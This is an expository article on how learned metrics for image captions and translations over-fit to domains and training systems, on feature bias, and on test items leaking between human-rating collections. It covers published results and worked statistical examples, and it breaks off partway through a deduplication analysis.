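# Over-fitting and feature bias in learned evaluation metrics

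## Learned evaluators of image captions and the objection raised in 2019

A learned evaluator, or learned metric, is a trained model that scores the output of other models. Researchers who build systems for captioning photographs, translating text or generating images cannot pay people to rate every output of every version, so they use a learned evaluator instead and compare systems by their average score. The usual evidence that an evaluator works is that its scores agree with human ratings on a sample of outputs.

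A learned evaluator can agree well with people on average and still have two faults. It over-fits a domain when it agrees with people on material like its training data but agrees less on other material. Feature bias is an error in comparing systems that arises when the evaluator weights the features it can detect differently from how people do. A feature is any property of an input that the evaluator can detect, such as a colour named in a caption or a direction in the numbers that a neural network computes. In 2019 a group based at the University of Western Australia raised both concerns about a metric for image captions that researchers at Cornell had published the year before.

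### Captions, references and embeddings

A captioning system writes a sentence describing an image. The sentence to be scored is called the candidate. Benchmarks usually also supply references, often five, which are captions that people wrote for the same image. One reference is rarely enough, because very different sentences can be right. Berger, Stanovsky and colleagues, in *Surveying the Landscape of Image Captioning Evaluation*, show a photograph with several valid captions that share no content words. They also point out that what makes a caption good depends on its purpose. A newspaper caption adds to the photograph, while a caption for a blind reader has to replace it. Most captioning research aims to produce captions that can replace the image.

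To test a metric, researchers need captions that people have scored. The standard set is Flickr8k-Expert, in which three experts each rated 5,664 image-caption pairs from 1 (the caption has nothing to do with the image) to 4 (it describes the image without errors). Newer sets are much larger. Polaris, from 2024, contains 131,020 judgments by 550 people on the output of ten captioning systems.

Many metrics rely on encoders, which are trained networks that turn an image or a sentence into a list of numbers called an embedding. CLIP, an OpenAI model that comes up often in this subject, has one encoder for images and one for text. Its developers trained the two together on 400 million captioned images from the web. In the version most common in captioning work, each encoder outputs 512 numbers. Training pushed the embeddings of an image and its caption towards the same direction and pushed mismatched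 pairs apart. Cosine similarity measures how closely the directions of two embeddings match, and is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. None of the 512 numbers has a label such as "red" or "two people".

### Four families of metric

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do learned image captioning metrics generalize?*, sort captioning metrics into four families.

The oldest family of metrics measures the overlap between the candidate and the references. BLEU, borrowed from machine translation, computes what share of the candidate's word sequences (single words, pairs, triples and so on) also occur in the references, and lowers the score of very short candidates. CIDEr also compares word sequences, but gives less weight to those that are common across captions, so a match on "a man in a" counts for little. SPICE compares meaning. It uses a parser to convert each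 caption into a scene graph, a list of objects, attributes and relations, and measures how many entries the lists share. "A black bird on a branch" would yield the objects "bird" and "branch", the attribute "black" and the relation "on". None of these metrics takes the image as an input. They take little compute and are fixed in advance. In the 314 captioning papers that Berger and colleagues reviewed, BLEU, CIDEr, SPICE and two similar metrics, METEOR and ROUGE, have been far more common than any others since 2015, although that has begun to change.

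Metrics based on embedding similarity compare the candidate with the image directly. Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, defined the best-known one as

$$\text{CLIPScore}(c, v) = 2.5 \times \max(\cos(c, v),\, 0)$$

where $c$ is CLIP's embedding of the candidate and $v$ its embedding of the image. In practice the cosine runs from about 0 to about 0.4, so the factor 2.5 only stretches the scale towards 0 to 1. A cosine of 0.3 becomes a score of 0.75, and the order of captions does not change. CLIPScore needs no references and no human ratings. A variant, RefCLIPScore, takes the harmonic mean of this score and the highest cosine between the candidate and any reference.

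Regression metrics are trained to predict human scores. Polos (Wada, Kaneda and colleagues, 2024) uses CLIP and a second encoder that handles only text. It pairs the candidate caption with the image using CLIP embeddings, and with a reference caption using first CLIP embeddings and then the text encoder's. For each of these three pairings, a small network receives both embeddings, their absolute difference and their element-by-element product. From all of these it produces a single score between 0 and 1, and if there are several references, Polos takes the highest score. Training adjusts the network to reduce the squared difference from the human score. DENEB, a successor, processes all the references at once and is designed to resist hallucinations, meaning captions that mention things absent from the image. Pearl is a third metric of this kind. Each metric has its own collection of human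 ratings: Polaris for Polos, Nebula for DENEB and Spica for Pearl.

The last family is judges, large language or vision-language models prompted or fine-tuned to give a rating. CLAIR prompts a language model to rate how well the candidate matches the references, without the image. FLEUR gives the image to a vision-language model. Rigel is a vision-language judge further trained on human scores. A judge that prints a single digit produces many ties, so Zhang and colleagues instead averaged the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model gives each one. If a judge assigns 60% probability to a rating of 7 and 40% to 8, on a scale from 0 to 9, the score is 7.4 divided by 9, or 0.82. Judges are orders of magnitude slower than regression metrics.

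The table gives published agreement with the Flickr8k experts, as Kendall's τ (described in the next part) multiplied by 100. Zhang and colleagues list the figures for Pearl and Rigel, and the rest appear in the survey *Image Captioning Evaluation in the Age of Multimodal LLMs* (2025).

| Metric | Family | Uses the image | Fitted to human scores | τ × 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-4 | overlap | no | no | 30.8 |
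| CIDEr | overlap | no | no | 43.9 |
| SPICE | overlap | no | no | 44.9 |
| CLIPScore | embedding similarity | yes | no | 51.2 |
| Polos | regression | yes | yes | 56.4 |
| DENEB | regression | yes | yes | 56.8 |
| Pearl | regression | yes | yes | 58.6 |
| CLAIR | judge | no | no | 48.3 |
| FLEUR | judge | yes | no | 53.0 |
| Rigel | judge | yes | yes | 59.9 |

Every metric in the table that uses the image agrees with the experts better than every metric that does not. The image cannot be credited with the whole difference, because the later metrics also have better encoders and more training data, and several learned from human ratings. The table does show that evaluators containing a trained image network, the kind criticized in 2019, have since become the norm among the strongest metrics.

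### Counting agreement with people

Researchers check a metric against human judgments at two levels. Caption-level correlation measures how well the two agree on individual captions. System-level correlation compares each system's average metric score with its average human rating. Averaging cancels errors that vary in direction from caption to caption, but not errors that consistently favour one system, so feature bias matters most when the purpose is to rank systems.

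For single captions the usual statistic is Kendall's τ. Suppose people and a metric have scored four captions like this:

| Caption | Human score | Metric score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0.9 |
| B | 3 | 0.5 |
| C | 2 | 0.6 |
| D | 1 | 0.2 |

Four captions make six pairs. In five of them (A and B, A and C, A and D, B and D, C and D) the metric and the people agree on which caption is better. These pairs are concordant. The pair of B and C is discordant, since people put B first and the metric puts C first. With no ties, τ is the number of concordant pairs minus the number of discordant pairs, divided by the number of all pairs:

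$$\tau = \frac{5 - 1}{6} = 0.67$$

Perfect agreement gives 1, a completely reversed order gives −1, and random scores give about 0. Only the order counts, so τ would be the same if the metric had given A a score of 0.61 instead of 0.9.

Ties complicate this, and human ratings on a four-point scale contain a great many. Change the human score of B to 2, so that B and C tie. Five concordant pairs remain and no discordant one. The variant τ_b divides by the geometric mean of the number of pairs without a human tie and the number without a metric tie, which gives 5/√(5 × 6) = 0.91. The variant τ_c, which most captioning papers use, is

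$$\tau_c = \frac{2(C - D)}{n^2 (m-1)/m}$$

where $C$ and $D$ count concordant and discordant pairs, $n$ is the number of captions and $m$ the number of distinct human scores. Here that is 10/(16 × 2/3) = 0.94. So the same four captions yield 0.91 or 0.94.

Old results are hard to compare because papers mixed the two variants, as Hessel and colleagues found when they tried to reproduce earlier work. They found a bigger effect from how researchers treated the three expert ratings of each Flickr8k caption. SPICE scores 44.9 when the ratings are kept as separate data points and 52.9 when they are averaged first. Differences of a point or so between papers therefore mean very little unless both followed the same procedure.

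### The critic of 2018

The objection concerned a metric that Cui, Yang and colleagues (2018) proposed in *Learning to Evaluate Image Captioning*. They framed evaluation as a Turing test, in which a good caption is one that a trained critic judges to be written by a person. The metric belongs to none of the four families, because it was trained neither on human ratings nor on matching images with captions. The critic scores a candidate caption in five steps.

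1. A ResNet-152, an image network with 152 layers that had already learned to classify the photographs of the ImageNet collection, turns the image into 2,048 numbers. Its weights stay fixed throughout.
2. An LSTM, a network that processes a sentence word by word and keeps a running summary, turns a reference caption into a second list of numbers.
3. The same LSTM, with the same weights, encodes the candidate.
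4. A further layer combines the three lists. One version joins them end to end and passes them through a non-linear layer. Another multiplies the candidate's numbers with those of the image and reference, in a compressed form. Both gave comparable results.
5. A classifier outputs the probability that a person wrote the candidate and the probability that a machine did.

The first of those two probabilities is the score:

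$$\text{score}(\hat{c}) = P(\hat{c} \text{ is human-written} \mid \text{image, reference})$$

If an image has several references, the critic runs once with each and the results are averaged.

Training needs examples of both classes, and captioning datasets contain plenty of human captions. For the other class, Cui and colleagues used the output of captioning systems and added deliberately spoiled sentences: human captions taken from other images, captions with their words shuffled, and captions with some words replaced at random. Without these additions, the critic was easy to fool, even with strings of random words. The method required no human ratings, which was a large practical advantage when the biggest set of ratings suitable for training held about 12,000 judgments.

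To evaluate a captioning system, one splits its captions into two halves, trains a critic on each half together with human captions, and uses each critic to score the half it did not train on. This is awkward because each system needs newly trained critics, so two systems on the same leaderboard are scored by critics with different weights.

In 2018 the critic reached a τ of 0.466 on the Flickr8k expert ratings, only slightly above the 0.456 of SPICE, the best of the older metrics. Agreement between the human experts was 0.736. CLIPScore and all later metrics do better than the critic. The test was also an odd one for a critic of machine captions, because the candidates in Flickr8k-Expert are all human captions, many of them attached to the wrong image. For this test, Cui and colleagues trained the critic only on right and wrong pairings of human captions with images. The result therefore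 shows how well the critic judges whether a caption fits its image, but gives almost no evidence of whether it can rate machine-written sentences.

The system-level result looked much stronger. Across 12 entries to the 2015 COCO captioning challenge, a contest on Microsoft's COCO photographs, the critic's average scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.939 with the share of captions that people found at least as good as a human one. Pearson's correlation measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line. The figure for SPICE was 0.759. Hessel and colleagues later gave reasons to distrust this benchmark for any metric. The human judgments concern captions for the test images, while the metrics score captions for the validation images, because only those are public. Two of the 12 entries have identical validation captions although their test scores differ. With so few data points,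 anyone who tries enough metrics will find one that correlates well by chance.

### Four claims against it

Sharif, White and colleagues (2019) replied in the paper that introduced their own metric, LCEval. They called the critic promising, because the image gives an evaluator information that may well be useful, but they made four claims against it.

1. **Over-fitting.** An evaluator that uses the image is more prone to over-fit a domain. A trained image-processing system makes the whole evaluator much more complex, and they expected that to raise the ordinary risk of over-fitting.
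2. **Biased comparison.** Such an evaluator may favour captioners that pick up the same image features. They named colour, shape and objects as things an evaluator might detect readily even where they matter little to an ideal caption.
3. **Attribution.** No one can tell whether the critic's gain comes from its image features or from its sentence embeddings, because the 2018 paper did not report how much the image raised agreement with people.
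4. **Interpretability.** The numbers that come out of an image network and an LSTM are hard to interpret, so it is hard to learn what a given score rests on.

The second claim is the least obvious of the four. For example, two systems might caption a photograph of a red bus that has stopped to let an ambulance through. One writes "a red bus on a street" and the other writes "a bus makes way for an ambulance". Most people would probably prefer the second caption. But if the evaluator relies on an image network that has learned to recognise buses and the colour red, but has no good representation of making way, it would have more evidence for the first. If the first system's own image network has the same strengths, the system will keep producing the kind of caption that the evaluator scores highly. The evaluator would then reward the system for sharing its bias, and testing on more images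 would not reduce the error.

Sharif and colleagues also warned that small, deliberate changes to an image can mislead an image network, and hence the evaluator. They wanted a metric to rest on information that captioning systems do not have. The reference captions of the COCO test set meet this requirement because, unlike the images, they are not public. The argument is only partly convincing, since the reference captions of the training images are public and a system can learn the usual style of COCO captions from them.

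The paper argues for all four claims in a few paragraphs of its survey of related work, but does not test them. Its experiments concern LCEval's own inputs, and none of them compares evaluators trained with and without the image, tests the critic on a new kind of photograph, or looks for captioners that the critic over-rates. The first two claims are suitably worded as risks.

The two claims also differ in strength. The over-fitting claim relies on the complexity of the image network, but the critic's image network had fixed weights. Training on captions could alter only the word vectors, the LSTM and the layers above, so the added capacity to over-fit was smaller than 152 layers might suggest. The ResNet was trained on ImageNet, however, and may still work poorly on images unlike those. The attribution claim is stronger because it concerns what a paper contains. Cui and colleagues had compared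 critics with and without the image, but only on how well they told human captions from machine ones, not on how well they agreed with human ratings. The claims are also distinct, since an evaluator with clearly named inputs can still over-fit and an opaque one can still rank systems correctly.

### LCEval's own design

LCEval evaluates a caption without using the image. It was developed from NNEval, a neural network by Sharif, White and colleagues (2018) that takes as input the scores of existing metrics, including BLEU, METEOR, CIDEr and SPICE. LCEval expands these inputs to three groups of comparisons between the candidate caption and its references.

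The lexical group compares words using the share of the candidate's one- to four-word sequences that occur in the references, the share of a reference's words that occur in the candidate, the longest common subsequence, METEOR and CIDEr. The semantic group compares meaning using SPICE and two measures based on word embeddings. One measures how far one sentence's words would have to move in the embedding space to match the other's, and the other compares each sentence's average word embedding. The syntactic group compares grammar. A parser links each word to the word it depends on, and LCEval counts how many of the resulting chains also occur in a reference. For example, "A bird by some leaves" contains the two-word chains "a bird", "bird by", "by leaves" and "leaves some".

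All these values go into a network with a single hidden layer of 12 units, which outputs the probability that a person wrote the candidate caption. Both sides of the dispute therefore trained their metrics to judge whether a person wrote a caption, and disagreed only about the inputs. Berger and colleagues classify both the critic and NNEval as metrics that test whether a caption is human-like.

For training, Sharif and colleagues used photographs from the Flickr30k collection, each with three human captions and three from the captioning systems Show and Tell, Show, Attend and Tell, and Adaptive Attention. After removing overlaps with their test data, they had 132,984 captions. They used human ratings only to decide when to stop training, choosing the point where τ on a set of rated Flickr8k captions was highest. On Composite, a different set of rated captions, LCEval reached a τ of 0.418,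 against 0.349 for SPICE and 0.396 for NNEval. On the 12 COCO entries, its correlation with the share of captions judged at least as good as a human's was 0.86. The critic reached 0.82 when trained without spoiled sentences and 0.94 when trained with them, though it had the advantage of training on captions from the systems it scored.

Each input to LCEval has a name and a stated rule, which answers the complaint about interpretability, at least for the inputs. Sharif and colleagues could also remove one group of inputs at a time and retrain, which they presented as their answer to the attribution problem. However, LCEval depends entirely on what the reference writers chose to mention. If a caption correctly describes a blanket that no reference mentions, that detail can only count against the caption when it is compared with the references.

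Leaving out the image does not protect LCEval from over-fitting either. Its weights reflect one photo collection and the typical mistakes of three captioning systems from 2015 to 2017. Sharif and colleagues wrote that the metric would need new training examples as captioning systems improved.

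## Over-fitting to a subject domain or to the systems seen in training

In 2019 Sharif and colleagues warned of domain over-fitting, where a metric agrees less with human scores on unfamiliar material, but they did not measure it. Most measurements since then come from machine translation, where researchers build metrics much as captioning researchers do but have human scores for more kinds of text.

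A held-out split can detect ordinary over-fitting, because a model that has memorised its training examples does worse on new examples from the same collection, provided that none of them also occur in the training data. It cannot detect domain over-fitting, because the held-out examples come from the same photo collection and captioning systems as the training examples, and an evaluator could do very well on them and still fail on X-rays.

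The word "domain" has no agreed definition. Pourmostafa Roshan Sharami (2026), in *Toward Domain-Specific Machine Translation and Quality Estimation Systems*, distinguishes definitions based on provenance (where a text comes from), topic and genre. He prefers provenance because others can observe and reproduce it. By that definition, an evaluator's domain also includes the systems that produced its training examples.

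Training can tie an evaluator to a domain at two stages, the first of which is training the encoder. An image network that never had to learn a category for people, for example, may represent them poorly, and later stages cannot recover what the embedding has lost. The second stage fits the evaluator to human scores, or to examples of human and machine output. Here the embedding may be adequate, but the evaluator has learned from only one kind of material what gets a high rating. The first problem requires a better encoder, and the second requires new ratings or outputs.

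### The biomedical test

By 2022, metrics fitted to human scores were winning the yearly metrics comparison at WMT, the main machine translation conference. The comparison's organisers called these metrics "robust to different domains". But most of the human scores used for fitting came from earlier WMT comparisons, and domains such as news return from year to year.

Zouhar, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuned Machine Translation Metrics Struggle in Unseen Domains*, tested the claim on abstracts of biomedical papers. Linguists with medical experience marked the category and severity of each error in translations from 21 participants in a WMT biomedical task, producing about 25,000 judgments in 11 language directions. The biomedical text shared only somewhat less vocabulary with the WMT domains than news did, with an average overlap of 0.436 compared with 0.486.

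The study compared four kinds of metric. Surface metrics, such as BLEU, count matching words or characters. A second kind uses a pre-trained model without fitting it to human scores. BERTScore, for example, compares word embeddings. Fine-tuned metrics, such as COMET, feed embeddings of the source, the translation and the reference into a small network fitted to human scores. The last kind prompts a language model. The table averages the published Kendall's τ values for single segments, usually sentences.

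| Kind of metric | τ on WMT text | τ on biomedical text | Lead over surface metrics, WMT | Lead over surface metrics, biomedical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surface (3 metrics) | 0.142 | 0.168 | – | – |
| Pre-trained only (3) | 0.184 | 0.245 | 0.043 | 0.077 |
| Fine-tuned (7) | 0.286 | 0.220 | 0.145 | 0.051 |
| Prompted (2) | 0.251 | 0.166 | 0.109 | −0.002 |

The fine-tuned metrics lost about two thirds of their lead. All seven had a lower τ on biomedical text than on WMT text, while all three pre-trained metrics had a higher one. The ranking of individual metrics also changed. A version of COMET fitted to WMT error annotations had the highest τ on WMT text, 0.328, but fell to 0.249 on biomedical text. Prism-src, which uses the probability that a translation model assigns to the translation, rose from 0.121 to 0.267 and overtook it. The best metric on biomedical text was still a fine-tuned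 one, another version of COMET, at 0.284, although it too had scored higher on WMT text.

Zouhar and colleagues ran three further experiments to find the cause. In the first, they retrained COMET with varying amounts of WMT data. One pass over WMT's overall quality ratings raised τ from 0.118 to 0.324 on WMT text and from 0.071 to 0.282 on biomedical text, and more passes changed little. Agreement stayed lower on biomedical text throughout, but training on WMT data improved it in both domains, so COMET did not start as a good biomedical metric and then get worse.

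The second experiment added biomedical judgments to the training data. τ rose from 0.287 to 0.313 with 1,000 of them and to 0.328 with 6,000, so COMET's design can cope with such text. The third experiment further trained the encoder, which COMET and BERTScore share, on biomedical text. This improved BERTScore but not COMET. Zouhar and colleagues concluded that the fitting to human scores, rather than the encoder, limited COMET. This is good evidence that the two stages can fail separately, though it comes from one encoder and one unfamiliar domain.

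The table's last two columns are based on the assumption that surface metrics work equally well everywhere. The study's figures make this doubtful, since BLEU's τ rose from 0.134 to 0.213 while that of TER, another surface metric, fell from 0.140 to 0.100. The finding that fine-tuned and pre-trained metrics moved in opposite directions does not depend on the surface-metric baseline. But the two test sets also differed in their translation systems, annotators and share of error-free segments (72% in the biomedical set and 45% in WMT's).

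### Newer translation metrics

In *Who Watches the Watchmen?*, Schmidt, Wahle and colleagues (2026) made these criticisms of the earlier study and designed a test that avoids most of the confounds. They had the same six systems translate three kinds of English text: WMT news, documents of the European Medicines Agency, and log entries by shift workers in pharmaceutical and chemical plants. The logs are company property, so they are unlikely to be in language models' training data. For each target language (German, Korean or Chinese), the same annotators judged all three domains. The study tested recent metrics that need no reference translation.

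On single segments, the fine-tuned metrics ordered pairs of translations as people did about as often on the plant logs as on news. When ranking whole systems, the metrics came close to human agreement on news but fell short of it on the logs. On the logs, people agreed with one another almost completely (reaching 0.96 or more, where 1 is perfect), while the metrics mostly scored between 0.78 and 0.87.

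Noise in individual human ratings explains this. If two people often disagree about a single segment, a mediocre metric can agree with either of them about as well as they agree with each other. Averaging several people's scores removes much of this noise. For German, replacing one annotator's score with the mean of four raised the metrics' agreement by 0.06 on news but only by 0.03 on the medicines documents, although the human scores became more consistent by nearly the same amount in both. Averaging several metrics brought no meaningful gain, which suggests that they make the same errors. A raw τ that holds steady across two domains proves little on its own, so Schmidt and colleagues recommend reporting a metric's agreement with people alongside the agreement among people.

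They also found a likely mechanism, in that the fine-tuned metrics seem to treat correct but unfamiliar text as errors. These metrics scored the plant logs 0.37 points too low on a standardised scale. One of them, xCOMET, also marks the words it treats as errors. On the logs, it caught 80% of the text that people had marked as errors, but people had marked only 23% of the text it marked. On news, the figures were 46% and 27%.

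On the German medicines documents, the fine-tuned metrics penalised some systems more than others, which changed the ranking. People gave DeepL a standardised score of +0.41 and the open model X-ALMA −1.55, while the metrics gave DeepL −1.20 and X-ALMA +0.34. This reversal did not appear for Korean or Chinese.

Language-model judges avoid part of the problem. Schmidt and colleagues ran the GEMBA prompt on GPT-4o and found that it did not score any domain consistently too high or too low, and they recommend language-model judges for comparing quality across domains. But *LocQE* (Hämmerl, Bretschner and Wuebker, 2026) found that such judges can be weak at comparing two translations of the same sentence. It tested whether metrics scored a reviewer's correction above the original machine translation in localisation, the translation of material such as interface labels and product documentation.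 On the company's own data, COMETKiwi, a fine-tuned metric, did only slightly better than guessing, and GEMBA with GPT-4.1 did worse still. On a separate dataset with one human-scored translation per source sentence, GEMBA's scores matched the human scores much better than COMETKiwi's did. Which evaluator is more robust therefore depends on whether the translations being compared are of the same sentence or of different sentences.

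In localisation, metrics can also fail at the encoder. French typography puts a non-breaking space before an exclamation mark, and reviewers object when it is missing. COMETKiwi scored a sentence 84.83 both with and without the space, because its tokeniser, which cuts text into units for the encoder, discards such characters. More ratings could not have fixed this, so Hämmerl and colleagues had to change the tokeniser before the metric could learn the rule. But new data were enough for the general shift in domain. Training on 10,000 to 20,000 examples derived from reviewers' corrections, less than 1% of the original training data, raised the share of correct preferences by 6.1 to 13.8 percentage points.

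Learned metrics may also be less reliable on informal writing. In *Beyond "To whom it may concern"* (2026), COMET and a language-model judge disagreed in 21–50% of cases on conversations and social media, and in about 10% on more formal text. COMET gave lower scores to better but more informal translations, though the rather formal references may partly explain this.

Learned metrics can give high scores to outputs that hardly count as translations. *Remedy-R* (2025) reports that xCOMET gave 73.8% to an empty translation and 82.0% to an untranslated copy of the source. Training sets made of real systems' output contain few such cases. The Remedy-R metric, which writes out its reasoning before scoring, gave empty translations scores near zero.

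The WMT comparisons no longer support a general claim of robustness. Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025) reported in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* that large language models did well at ranking systems, while older reference-based metrics did better on single segments. Robustness across languages remained a major challenge. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) compared four language models with human annotators on WMT25 data in 44 language pairs. In 20 to 32 of those pairs, depending on the model, people agreed with one another significantly better than with the model. They agreed significantly better with the model in only three to eight pairs.

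### Paintings, doodles and infographics

For captions, the broadest test of this kind is MCEval, which Inoue, Goto and colleagues (2026) introduced in *DISCODE*. It has 1,000 images from each of six visual domains. Four commercial models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote the captions, and three people chose the better of two captions for each image. Images on which the three did not all agree were replaced. For four of the domains, the table gives the percentage of pairs in which a metric made the same choice as people, where guessing would give 50.

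| Metric | Photographs | Paintings | Doodles | Infographics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIDEr | 66.7 | 64.5 | 62.8 | 60.2 |
| CLIPScore | 79.2 | 78.0 | 75.4 | 66.7 |
| PAC-S | 80.7 | 71.1 | 67.5 | 58.7 |
| Polos | 81.3 | 75.0 | 76.8 | 69.0 |
| FLEUR | 84.7 | 83.6 | 45.6 | 86.0 |
| G-VEval (GPT-4o) | 86.0 | 80.2 | 76.9 | 81.0 |

Like CLIPScore, PAC-S compares embeddings of the image and the caption, but its developers trained the encoders further for this task. It scores 1.5 points higher than CLIPScore on photographs, but 6.9 points lower on paintings and 8.0 lower on infographics. Inoue and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning on real images explains the losses of both PAC-S and Polos. The evidence for Polos is mixed. It scores higher than CLIPScore on photographs and lower on paintings, which fits their explanation, but it also scores 2.3 points higher on infographics. Polos also has the advantage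 of a reference caption.

CLIPScore was never fitted to human scores, so its own drop of 12.5 points on infographics must have another cause. CLIP may represent infographics badly, or the pairs may be harder. CIDEr ignores the image and still lost 6.5 points there, which suggests that difficulty accounts for some of CLIPScore's drop.

A metric's performance can depend heavily on its underlying model. FLEUR prompts a vision-language model without further training, so fitting to human ratings cannot explain why it did worse than guessing on doodles. When Inoue and colleagues ran the same method on a newer and larger model, its accuracy on doodles rose from 45.6% to 76.3%.

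### Evaluators fitted to particular captioners

An evaluator that learns to tell human captions from machine captions also depends on which captioning systems produced the machine captions it was trained on. Sharif and colleagues tested this by training three versions of LCEval, each on the output of a single captioner. They expected better captioners to produce better training data, and measured each version's agreement with human scores on the Composite captions.

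| Machine captions in training | Training examples | Kendall's τ |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive Attention (strongest captioner) | 88,656 | 0.403 |
| Show, Attend and Tell | 88,656 | 0.417 |
| Show and Tell (weakest captioner) | 88,656 | 0.421 |
| All three | 132,984 | 0.418 |

The result went against their expectation. They concluded that an evaluator needs training on the output of bad systems, and that leaving it out does more harm than leaving out good output. Another explanation is that the test favoured the metric trained on the older captioner. Composite and Show and Tell both date from 2015, while Adaptive Attention is from 2017. If the machine captions in the test resembled Show and Tell's, the metric trained on that system had the training data closest to the test. The experiment cannot separate the two explanations, and the spread of 0.018 is small in any case.

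A second test is a reason to be cautious about simply pooling systems. On pairs of captions from Pascal-50S, the version trained on all three captioners was the best at choosing between a human and a machine caption, with 90.1% correct. But it was the worst at choosing between two machine captions, which is closer to what a leaderboard requires. It got 65.4% of those pairs correct, while the single-captioner versions got 67.7% to 69.7%.

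Cui and colleagues' metric depends much more on the system being evaluated, because that captioner supplies all the ordinary machine captions used to train its critic. Scoring only held-out captions guards against ordinary over-fitting, but scores from critics trained for different captioners may not be comparable.

An idealised case helps. Leave out the spoiled sentences and suppose that the critic is a perfect classifier, trained on equal numbers of captions from people and from one system. Its score for a caption $c$ would then be

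$$\text{score}(c) = \frac{h(c)}{h(c) + g(c)}$$

where $h(c)$ is the probability that a person writes this caption for the image and $g(c)$ the probability that the system does. Say that people write "a man riding a wave on a surfboard" for 1% of surfing photographs, system A for 9% and system B for 3%. The same caption for the same photograph then scores 1/(1 + 9) = 0.10 if it comes from A and 1/(1 + 3) = 0.25 if it comes from B. Scores of single captions are therefore not comparable between systems.

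Average scores are better suited to comparing systems. In the ideal case, a system that writes exactly as people do would average 0.5, and one that never writes a caption a person would write would average 0. Each average measures how hard it is to tell that system from people, on the same scale for every system, but this is not the same as quality. A habit such as opening every caption with "there is" could make a system easy to identify and ruin its score even if readers did not mind it. In practice, critics also differ in how well their training went, so Cui and colleagues suggest training several and averaging their scores.

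In practice the averages did agree with human opinion on the 12 COCO entries, but that benchmark is too small and too flawed for the result to be conclusive. Using one critic for all systems would make individual scores comparable, but it would again be unclear how the critic scores a system that was not in its training data.

### What retraining costs

Retraining on captions from newer systems is usually recommended to keep a learned evaluator current. Sharif and colleagues, who recommended it, admitted that the scores would then "hold little absolute meaning". A 0.6 from one version may not represent the same quality as a 0.6 from the next. Benchmark organisers can keep scores comparable by saving every system's outputs and rescoring them all with each new version, but the scores in old papers still depend on the version that produced them.

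In their localisation experiments, Hämmerl and colleagues retrained COMETKiwi only on pairs of better and worse translations. It became better at choosing within a pair, but its scores collapsed into a band about 0.04 wide and agreed less with human scores across different sentences. Mixing the pairs with examples that had numerical targets kept the scores spread out and improved both the choices within pairs and the agreement with human scores. Even then, the retrained metric did worse than the original on ACES, a general collection of translation errors.

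## Test items that leak into training, and what a reported correlation measures

In November 2026, Zhang and colleagues compared the training and test data of Polaris, Nebula and Spica, the collections of human ratings behind the captioning metrics Polos, DENEB and Pearl. Test items from one collection often appeared in the training data of another. They measured how much this overlap raises a metric's score, then examined what Kendall's τ measures on these test sets once the shared items are removed.

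### Three collections built on one another

All three collections come from researchers at Keio University. Wada and colleagues released Polaris first. In *DENEB*, Matsuda, Wada and Sugiura (2024) extended Polaris to about three times as many images to create Nebula. In *LLM-Free Image Captioning Evaluation in Reference-Flexible Settings*, Hirano, Wada and colleagues (2025) then published Spica, the largest of the three with 333,397 ratings, together with Pearl. Human ratings are expensive, so it makes sense to reuse old ones. Reuse becomes a problem when someone trains a metric on one collection and tests it on another, and some of the test items are also in the training set.

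Matsuda and colleagues did guard against a different leak. They took their photographs from the validation sets of COCO and nocaps, a collection with more varied objects, because captioning systems may have trained on COCO's training images. This precaution does not address overlap between the test items and the metric's own training data.

File names differ between the collections, so Zhang and colleagues matched images and captions by content. They decoded every image file to raw pixels and computed a hash, a short code that in practice is the same only for identical pixels. They treated two candidate captions as the same only if the text was identical. A test sample (one stored entry) is "duplicated" if its image and candidate occur together in a training set with a human score, and "image only" if the image occurs there only with other captions. All other samples have unseen images. The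 table gives the share of duplicated samples.

| Training set | Metrics trained on it | Polaris test | Nebula test | Spica test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polaris | Polos | 0 | 24.4% | 43.3% |
| Nebula | DENEB | 50.2% | 0 | 0 |
| Spica | Pearl, Rigel | 68.4% | 0.1% | 2.2% |

The older benchmarks barely overlap with the training data. The two Flickr8k sets share no samples with any training set, and Composite shares one sample with Nebula's training set and one with Spica's.

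Duplicated image-caption pairs nearly always have the same human scores in both datasets. The average rating is identical for 96.7% of the pairs shared by Spica's training set and Polaris's test set, and for 99.9% of those shared by Nebula's training set and Polaris's test set. Training on Spica therefore exposes a metric to most of the scores it must predict on Polaris's test set.

The size of the overlap depends on whether one counts image-caption pairs or ratings. Polaris and Spica store one entry per rating, so a caption that eight people rated appears eight times, while Nebula stores one entry with the average. Spica's training set contains only 32% of the image-caption pairs in the Polaris test set, but those pairs have many ratings, so it contains 68.4% of the test set's ratings. The second figure is the relevant one because researchers compute τ over ratings.

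Exact matching misses copies of a photograph saved as different files, and captions that differ only by a full stop. A looser search for similar image embeddings and similar spelling raised each of the four large shares by less than one percentage point.

The Spica test set contains 3,287 of the 3,298 image-caption pairs in the Nebula test set, with the individual ratings instead of their averages. Good results on both are therefore not independent evidence of a metric's quality.

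### Separating memorisation from the loss of training data

A metric retrained without the duplicates might score lower simply because it had less data. Zhang and colleagues dealt with this by a difference-in-differences. They trained one model on the released training set and one on a deduplicated version, and compared the two models separately on each group of test samples. Losing useful data should cost the second model something on every group, whereas memorisation should help the first model only on the duplicated samples. For a group $g$, the gain from the released training set is

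$$\Delta_g = \tau_g(\text{released}) - \tau_g(\text{deduplicated})$$

and the part that is specific to duplicates is

$$I = \Delta_{\text{duplicated}} - \Delta_{\text{unseen image}}$$

Deduplication removed 13.7% of Pearl's training samples and 15.6% of DENEB's. Pearl also had a control training set, which kept the duplicates but lost the same number of other samples. Those samples resembled the duplicates in number of ratings and range of scores, but appeared in no test set. If the amount of data mattered most, a model trained on the control set should do about as badly as one trained on the deduplicated set.

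Pearl scored 61.32 on the Polaris test set with the duplicates and 57.61 without them, averaged over three training runs. (From here on, values of τ are multiplied by 100, and a point is one unit on that scale.) The table shows where the difference comes from.

| Polaris test samples | Number | Share with the lowest human score | Gain, released training set | Gain, matched control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
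| Duplicated | 17,856 | 3% | +6.4 | +7.4 |
| Image only | 5,987 | 84% | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| Unseen image | 2,279 | 24% | +1.2 | +0.2 |

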